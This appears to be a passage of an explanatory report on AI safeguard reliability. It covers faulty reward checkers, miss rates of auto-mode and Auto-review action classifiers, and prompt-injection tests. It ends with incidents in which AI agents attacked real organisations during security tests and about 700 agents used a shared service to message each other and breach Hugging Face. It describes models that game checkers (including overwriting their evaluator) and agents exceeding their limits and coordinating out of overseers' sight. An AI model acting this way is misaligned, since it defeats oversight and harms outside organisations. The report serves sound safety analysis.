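In other experiments, some models tolerated fewer checker errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers in training. In one of them, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4).

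Random errors can also lower the accuracy at which a model stops improving. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that errors weaken the reward but not this penalty, so the model settles at a worse balance between them. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in that study's experiments, depending heavily on the model. Estimating the checker's error rates and correcting for them improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in coding.

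The evidence for tolerance also comes largely from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use a version of Qwen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths test when trained with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. If so, it could improve on that test whatever the checker rewarded.

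### One word that ruined the training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model can learn to cause. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where software can check every answer perfectly, and built particular faults into the checker. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 500 new questions. Before training, the models got about 21% and 16% right under the same sampling settings.

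| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula style | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Approves answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
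| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The systematic false rejections did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. This let it improve at arithmetic as before, but after a delay.

Systematic false approvals were much worse, because the models learned to produce the wrong answers that the checker approved. When the checker approved near misses, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500 in training. Nearly all answers in a group then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising.

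The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different habits. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began its answers with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like a Python program and then made up its output, since nothing ran the code. The more it did this, the less it practised arithmetic. The same collapse occurred in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

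Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure called conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given to all the answers containing a trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while common ones with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value usually disappeared during training and did no harm.

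For example, the phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. A model rewarded for using the phrase repeated the question instead of answering it, and ended with a true score of 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of answers, and the model rewarded for using it ended with a true score of 89%.

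### Why the starting error rate predicts so little

Training with a checker that approved a random half of all wrong answers lowered the models' scores by 3 to 6 points. Training with a checker that approved only answers containing "reason step by" destroyed the model's ability, even though this checker made far fewer false approvals at the start. A comparison before training, by error rate or by J, would have favored the second checker, which did more harm.

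Making a checker less faulty can produce less accurate models. The checker that approved near misses accepted values both above and below the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues halved that range, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side, it gave fewer false approvals at the start, but the models ended up less accurate. A likely reason is that the new fault consistently rewarded errors in the same direction.

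The damage also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in its answers to these questions, and it learned almost as well from the checker with that fault as from a perfect one. A developer who had tested the checker only with this model would have found no problem.

Making the trigger unreliable protected the other models. When "python" earned a false approval only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger, and training was almost as good as with a perfect checker. Correct answers were always approved, so they earned approval more reliably than the trigger did, but that can't fully explain the result. The models got only about a fifth of the questions right at first, so the trigger would have earned approval more often.

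Using a perfect checker in some of the steps also helped. One step in ten was enough to prevent most of the damage from the faults that caused a plateau, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

The researchers planted these faults in a simple arithmetic task so that they could measure everything. A real checker may have several faults, and nobody knows in advance what triggers them.

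### Faults that models found by themselves

Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with checkers that nobody had sabotaged. In one study, a language model acting as the judge tended to approve answers that began like a piece of reasoning. After another model was trained with this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model had learned to give empty answers, which the judge approved.

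Models that can change the checker can exploit it more directly. In a study of coding tasks, a model that could overwrite the program evaluating it eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems on the first try.

Not every systematic fault leads to this. One study used programming tests that accepted some incorrect programs. This inflated the model's rewards but did not reduce its real accuracy, and the false approvals did not become more common over 800 training steps. The model apparently did not learn to exploit the faulty tests.

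Gupta and Joshi conclude from such cases that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly delay learning, and errors that a model can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or hardly at all. False approvals that a model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. This is well supported for small and medium-sized models on maths and coding tasks, but few of the studies trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. None trained AI agents on long tasks with a faulty checker, the case closest to the example service.

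### When a training signal needs the reliability of a gate

Errors in an ordinary measurement are tolerable because their rate stays about the same and the company can correct for them. But if a model in training can repeat the kind of answer that the checker wrongly approves, it produces such answers more often, and their share can grow from a few per cent to nearly all of its answers.

Training also gives a model many chances to find a fault in the checker. Egashira and colleagues generated 256 answers in each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. A trigger that appeared in one answer in 10,000 would have come up about 13 times. Their rare and harmful triggers usually disappeared, so that may not be enough for the model to adopt one, but a low rate at the start doesn't guarantee that the fault will stay hidden.

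If a model can exploit a checker's false approvals during training, the checker may therefore need to be as reliable as a component that enforces a hard limit. The developer has to show that the model can't reach such an error, which a low average error rate doesn't establish. A test on a fixed set of answers is weak evidence, because the model's answers change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that a checker recognised fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them became more capable.

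Repairing known faults helps but may leave others. In the study with the empty answers, the researchers retrained the judge on phrases that had produced false approvals. False approvals during training fell from an average of 655 per run to 42 and stopped causing collapses. A new search still found phrases that produced false approvals from the retrained judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

The company behind the example service could have this problem if it trained its agents with the detector it uses as a gate. Suppose the 10% of dangerous actions the detector misses are all wrapped in an unfamiliar kind of script. Training would reward agents for wrapping dangerous actions in that kind of script. If they learned to do it every time, the gate would let through all 1,000 dangerous actions a month instead of 100. The company would do better to keep the detector out of training and remeasure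 its miss rate on the newly trained agents' actions.

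## Measurements of classifiers that block an AI agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode is in everyday use and has a classifier approve commands instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for team customers, and Anthropic published the mode's first error rates on March 25, 2026. According to Anthropic's current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode by default on every plan.

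### Which actions the classifier checks

Claude Code applies fixed rules before it runs the classifier. If the user has written a rule that allows or forbids an action, Claude Code usually follows that rule. Otherwise, it lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without a check. The classifier checks almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Anthropic exempts edits within the project because checking each one would slow down routine work, and because developers can review these edits in version control.

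Some users write very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run. These rules would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier, so auto mode suspends the broad rules it recognises. Anthropic admits its list of these rules is incomplete.

The classifier's miss rate covers only the actions that reach it. If 10% of dangerous actions bypassed the classifier and it missed 17% of the rest, about 25% of all dangerous actions would go unblocked.

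The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier did worse on a test set of dangerous actions. When the classifier saw only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

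Both stages of the classifier receive the same input except for the final instruction. The first stage must answer with only "yes" or "no", while the second writes out its reasoning before deciding.

### What happens after a block

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, it ended the run if nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent in an unattended run now keeps working, but the action stays blocked.

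Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server is supposed to check it but returns no verdict. An outage therefore causes needless blocks instead of letting harmful actions through.

The limit of three blocks in a row also restricts how many times an agent can retry a dangerous action. If the classifier missed 17% of attempts at random, an agent that kept trying until the third block would still have a 43% chance of getting at least one attempt through.

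### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic measured false alarms on the 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on the 52 real dangerous actions and the 1,000 synthetic leaks. The 52 real actions were "overeager", meaning that the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
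|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. At these rates, the first stage alone would block about 84,900 harmless actions a month in the example service and allow 66 breaches. Both stages together would block about 4,000 harmless actions and allow 170 breaches. The second stage avoids about 780 needless blocks for every extra breach, so it is worth having only if a breach does less than 780 times as much harm as a needless block. That may well be true of a deleted branch that a colleague can restore, but not of a leaked customer database.

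The miss rate of 17% is uncertain because the sample is small. If it represents 9 misses in 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% for the first stage can't be a simple count of misses in 52 cases, since 3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it was calculated. Repeating the same 52 cases would show how consistent the classifier is, but wouldn't add new kinds of dangerous action.

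The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took all 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes. The agent then tried to overwrite the shared history of the code, and the classifier treated the request as permission. Such errors are systematic, so the miss rate depends on how often users give vague instructions. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. According to its current documentation, users who want to permit a blocked action must name the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite.

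These figures also describe an older version of the classifier. In March it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has changed the classifier's instructions and added to the information it receives.

### Why a few false alarms are bearable

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance of at least one needless block over 200 checked actions is 1 − 0.996^200, or 55%, if the errors are independent. A needless block typically leads to only one retry. If each one ended the session instead, auto mode would be nearly useless for long tasks.

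If errors were independent, three needless blocks in a row would occur in only about one such session in 80,000, but in practice they probably cluster. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, for example that a storage site belongs to the user's company. The agent's next attempt to use that site is then likely to be blocked too. An administrator can fix this by adding the site to a list of trusted ones.

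Evidence from customers is limited. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block. If all of those blocks were false alarms, the 0.4% false-alarm rate would imply about 26 checked actions per session. Some of the blocks were presumably correct, but Anthropic doesn't give the share.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

The classifier replaces human approval, so it matters how well people review requests. Users approved 93% of permission requests in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

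Anthropic measured people's miss rate directly in its study of 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. They refused the planted dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
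|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have let through 110 commands, only 6 fewer than the 116 that the classifier allowed alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. This suggests that the same commands were hard for both to catch, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

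Testers also became less alert as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The study is good evidence that people who approve a long stream of commands miss most of the dangerous ones. It is weaker evidence about how developers treat their own projects, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made the task easier for the classifier, because its usual weakness is judging consent. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, or how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If the vendor used only a few dozen different dangerous commands, the 89% figure would be less certain than expected from 1,053 trials.

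### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from customers who allow it to use their data. A language model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

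The difference could have causes other than the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the monitoring flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. For example, if each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions in the same amount of use, and the monitoring flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite equal harm. But auto mode sessions may be longer and contain more actions, in which case a per-session comparison would understate the classifier's benefit.

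### Apollo Research's attacks

In a two-week trial with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic dangerous actions into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of actions that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's systems. Apollo then tested the classifier again on actions that Anthropic had never seen.

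On this separate set, the improved classifier caught about half of what it had missed before, but missed about 2% of what it had caught. Had the original miss rate on the set been 12%, these changes would have brought it to about 7.8%:

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% ≈ 7.8%

Anthropic reports a fall from 12% to 7% across both sets. That figure includes the actions Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so the result on the separate set is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases. Even on the separate set, the changed classifier got some cases wrong that it had previously got right, which is a reason to repeat the earlier tests after every change.

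Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) discusses what makes a classifier that blocks an agent's actions hard to design, but gives no error rates. Developers have to decide whether the classifier should block a risky change when the agent writes it or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Early blocking stops harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent the harm. Developers also have to decide what counts as a user's permission in a task that runs for days.

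### No successful attack in 720 attempts

To test prompt injection, Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

If 720 independent attempts all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, so the attempts were not 720 different attacks. If a given scenario either always works or always fails, the test contains only 72 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 4%. The right limit is probably between the two, because a language model can respond differently to the same attack. Both limits apply only to attacks similar to those in the test.

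The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own and the classifier had almost nothing to block. Without auto mode, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. That is two successes in 2,160 attempts, if Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts on each of the three models.

Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode less than a month after these results appeared. Rehberger says the attack works 80% of the time.

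Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose Auto-review mode also uses a model to approve actions. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Auto mode had hardly any successful attacks to prevent, so the comparison doesn't show which gate is better. Anthropic describes the results as mainly a measurement of the underlying models.

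The comparison has other limits. Anthropic commissioned and published this test of a competitor's product, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before the results came out. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the web browser, which left out the protections built into both companies' browser tools. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning setting while the Claude models did not, but these differences favoured OpenAI, if anything.

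### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

OpenAI published measurements three months earlier. Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond those limits. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the reviewer usually also receives the agent's messages to the user and its tool results. This gives the reviewer more context but exposes it to any hostile text in those results.

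*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent then found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have asked 720 times.

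The seven denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. Trębacz and colleagues estimated false alarms from requests that users had approved, of which the reviewer denied 0.9%. Some of these denials may have been correct, since the researchers also say that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences.

OpenAI's researchers measured misses on synthetic cases because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer missed 9.7% of the overeager actions. It missed only 0.7% of prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The miss rate rose to 9.8%, 14 times as high, when the prompt injection cases also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and its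 researchers often agreed with that rating. The miss rate therefore depends heavily on which actions the tester counts as dangerous.

On MonitoringBench, a harder set of tests, the reviewer passed a dangerous run if it denied at least one action, and it passed 96.1% of these runs. This is an easier standard than catching every dangerous action. If each run had three dangerous steps, a reviewer that missed a third of such steps at random would still pass 96% of the runs. The standard is suitable if the harm requires all three steps, but if the first step deletes a database, stopping the third is too late.

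OpenAI's 9.7% for overeager actions falls within the wide interval around Anthropic's 17%, so the lower figure may not mean better performance. The two companies also used different cases, one set synthetic and the other real.

### Why the miss rates differ

| Dangerous cases | Who ran the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Anthropic | 5.7% |
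| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Research vendor paid by Anthropic | 11% |
| Synthetic actions in real sessions | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 12%, later 7% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | OpenAI, on Auto-review | 9.7% |

Auto mode's miss rate varies between tests because each test samples different dangerous actions. Sending a password to an unknown website is wrong under almost any instructions, but deleting a branch is wrong only if the user didn't ask for it. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of clear cases like the first and 60% of ambiguous ones like the second. If a tenth of the dangerous actions are ambiguous, it misses 10.5% overall. If half are ambiguous, the same classifier misses 32.5%.

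*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent stress test of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. The paper attributes the gap between this and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload.

Another source of variation is that a command's text doesn't always reveal its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes temporary files before a program is rebuilt. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another.

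The researchers, at Singapore Management University, tested six existing approval systems on two sets of tasks. One system was auto mode, run with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the test covers Anthropic's design rather than its product. Of 682 general tasks, between 14.8% and 21.2% ended in harm, depending on the system. Of 102 tasks where the harm was in a program that the command started, between 35.3% and 94.1% did. These figures can't go into the table above because they are shares of tasks that ended in harm, not of dangerous actions missed.

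A company therefore can't take the miss rate in its own service from any of these tests. To measure it, the company has to collect dangerous actions from its own agents, as Anthropic did.

### Better than human approval, or good enough

Anthropic mostly judges auto mode by whether it is safer than what users do now. The case for auto mode is strong by that standard. At the rates from the tester study, human reviewers in the example service would let through 864 dangerous actions a month, while the classifier would let through 110. Many users also skip some or all reviews. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and about half of the users who run Claude Code in a terminal have written rules that let some commands through without asking.

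Whether the classifier is an improvement depends on which reviewer it replaces. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully check every action. The testers' 13.6% doesn't apply to someone who looks at one important command a day. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when asked less often.

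A safer classifier can also lead people to give agents more work. At the rates in the tester study, the number of dangerous attempts would have to grow almost eightfold before the classifier let through as many as human reviewers do now. A company could see that much growth if it moved from supervised sessions to many agents running overnight.

The other standard is whether the remaining harm is acceptable. The example service's target is one breach in ten years, so 110 breaches a month is about 13,000 times too many, even though people would do worse. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

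Neither developer claims that its gate meets an absolute standard. In a post on how it contains its agents, Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". It has put more engineering effort into limiting what an agent can reach, through sandboxes and network restrictions, but says many of its most surprising security failures occurred in these controls. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like Auto-review ever to provide deterministic guarantees.

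Both standards are useful, for different actions. If a mistake is easy to undo, it is reasonable to compare the classifier with the human approval it replaces, because the company can count the losses and see whether they fall. If an action could cause irreversible harm, the comparison is a poor guide, because the company could also decide not to let the agent take the action. Anthropic's documentation accordingly tells users who need a hard guarantee to write a rule that denies the action in every mode. A user can instead tell the agent in conversation not to publish code, and the classifier will block attempts to do so, but it can lose track of the instruction if the software shortens a long conversation.

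Some actions can be made reversible by running them in a sandbox first. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the agent's workspace that has no access to the outside network. A language model then examines what the command did, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.7% of the general tasks and 7.8% of the tasks with a harmful program, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of the tasks in the second group. The language model still makes mistakes, but it judges what the command did instead of guessing from its text. This method works for deleted files but not for payments, because the system can't undo effects outside the sandbox.

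Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its own study gives little reason to trust their review when it is one of many requests, so the advice makes sense only if reviewers get few enough requests to consider each one carefully.

Making irreversible actions rare is not enough by itself either. If fixed permissions in the example service stopped all but one attempt a month, a classifier that missed 11% would still allow 1.3 irreversible breaches a year, 13 times the company's target. To meet the target with the same classifier, the company would have to reduce those attempts to about one a year.

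## Failure records from computer fleets and AI agent incidents

Operators of large computer fleets know how many machines they run and for how long, so they can calculate a failure rate. Companies that run AI agents rarely publish comparable figures, so reports on agent incidents are mainly evidence of why failures happen rather than how often.

### One interruption every three hours

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 language model on 16,384 graphics processors. Software and network faults caused some of them, but even if all of them count against the processors, each processor had a good record:

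16,384 processors × 54 days ÷ 419 interruptions = 2,112 days, or 5.8 years, per interruption

The whole cluster stopped about every three hours (419 interruptions in 54 days). All the processors work on one calculation, so a failure in one stops the rest. If the interruptions were independent, at nearly eight a day, the chance of a full day without one would be about 1 in 2,300.

Training can still finish because the software regularly saves a checkpoint (a copy of the model and its training state) and reloads the latest one after a crash. If it saves a checkpoint every 20 minutes and needs five minutes to restart, each interruption takes up 15 minutes on average, and 419 interruptions would add up to 105 hours, or 8% of the 54 days. Without checkpoints, training would restart from the beginning about every three hours.

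This schedule would fail on a cluster with ten times as many processors of the same reliability. An interruption would come every 19 minutes on average, and only about a third of the 20-minute intervals would end with a saved checkpoint. The operator would have to save more often or use more reliable parts.

### Processors that give wrong answers

A crash alerts the operator, but some faulty processors return a wrong result and keep running. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which deals with calculations on encrypted data, describes such errors as hardware failures that leave no log entry, exception or error report. If one occurs during training, nothing triggers the software to reload a checkpoint, and every checkpoint it saves after the error may contain the damage. If engineers notice the problem a week later, they lose a week of work, or more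 if they no longer have a checkpoint from before the error.

Google and Meta drew attention to these faults in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. A core is one of the separate calculating units in a processor. If one machine in 2,000 has a faulty core, a job on ten machines has a 0.5% chance of using one of them, and a job on 2,000 machines has a 63% chance.

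*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that Meta had found hundreds of faulty processors. One of them calculated 1.1 to the power 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it got many other calculations right. A program that used such results to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and lost them. These errors were systematic because they came from the particular device and recurred with the same calculation, unlike the random bit flips that radiation can cause. Repeating the calculation on the same core could give the same wrong answer, while running it on a different core would expose the fault.

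Operators can look for faulty cores by giving them calculations with known answers, but a core that fails only on certain values will pass unless the test includes those values. Defective chips also get past factory tests. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that this happens at least ten times as often as industry targets allow, for every type of computing chip in data centres. If the target were one defective chip in 10,000, a cluster of 16,384 chips would contain at least 16 defective ones instead of one or two. This figure doesn't show how many wrong results to expect, because one defective chip might err every minute and another once a year.

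Running every calculation twice would catch many silent errors but double the amount of computation. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in AI training, can be checked with much less. The software adds up each column of the first matrix and multiplies the resulting row of sums by the second matrix. The result should equal the column sums of the product. For two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications and the check only a million more. Rounding makes small differences normal, so the software has to tolerate them and can miss errors that small. When the check finds an error, the software can repeat the calculation or return to a checkpoint.

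### A test environment with an open connection

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during security tests. In these tests, an agent has to break into a computer set up for the purpose, and the testers switch off some safeguards to measure what the model can do. Staying within the exercise is a hard limit for the agent, because even one attack on a real company does harm.

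Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models breaking into the systems of three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Because this was a configuration error, the barrier would have failed on every demand, like the badly locked trip at Buncefield, rather than occasionally, like an imperfect filter.

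Each incident ended differently:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. Nobody stopped these attacks, and Anthropic discovered them later in its records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's own security system removed the package after about an hour.
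- An internal research model broke into a company's application, realised that the company was real, and stopped.

The last of these may have been luck rather than a working safeguard. That model continued the attack in most cases when Anthropic (2026) restarted it from points in the same record.

The matching name was a second mistake, which would have been harmless if the connection had been closed. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its staff believed the fictional company's name belonged to nobody, and it attributes the match to human oversight.

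Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The company had no process for verifying that the environment was sealed, no explicit boundaries in the instructions, and no monitor that could intervene during the test. It has since added a classifier that blocks actions that attempt to leave the environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

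Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents. The auto mode classifiers would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to the same mistaken conclusion as the model, that the environment was simulated. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after learning of the incidents, so this result is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

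Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. Later experiments showed that this explanation was incomplete. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. The open connection gave the models the opportunity to act this way, and a sealed environment would have hidden the tendency without removing it.

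### One supplier and three developers

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. These cases are separate from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. All three developers blamed a misconfiguration, and Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment.

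Three companies reporting the same kind of failure within weeks is at least as much evidence of a problem at a shared supplier as of a dangerous tendency shared by their models. A developer that hires an outside tester gains a second opinion on its model, but if its competitors hire the same tester, one mistake by that tester can affect all of them. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, but this isn't evidence that a Google model was involved in an incident.

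### How 700 agents got through the same gap

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, began in a test inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were meant to have no internet access and no contact with each other. Both limits depended on one shared service, which gave the agents software packages and could reach the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to get online and also used it to leave each other messages.

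Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

An escape rate measured on isolated agents would have predicted this outcome poorly. Suppose that 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, two get out on average, and the chance that at least one does is 86%. If the first one can tell the others how, hundreds may follow. The number of breaches then depends more on how far a discovery can spread than on how reliably each agent stays inside.

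The misbehaviour was also concentrated in tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. These were 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other. Some tasks were impossible, and an operator who had measured the agents' behaviour only on solvable tasks would have seen little of the misbehaviour.

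The first warnings came weeks before the attack. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents using the shared service to communicate and move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The security tool worked, but the alarm function as a whole failed, because it includes the people who respond.

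After the service crashed on July 4, engineers rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had a new message board and another way out. The engineers had fixed the known flaws but kept the design, in which one service supplied every agent and also had a connection to the outside.

It isn't clear that any safeguard ended the attack. Activity fell after many agents' runs ended early on July 12, but Wijk and colleagues could not establish why the runs ended. A week later, OpenAI stopped the test because of an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. It then linked its agents to the intrusion that Hugging Face had already made public.

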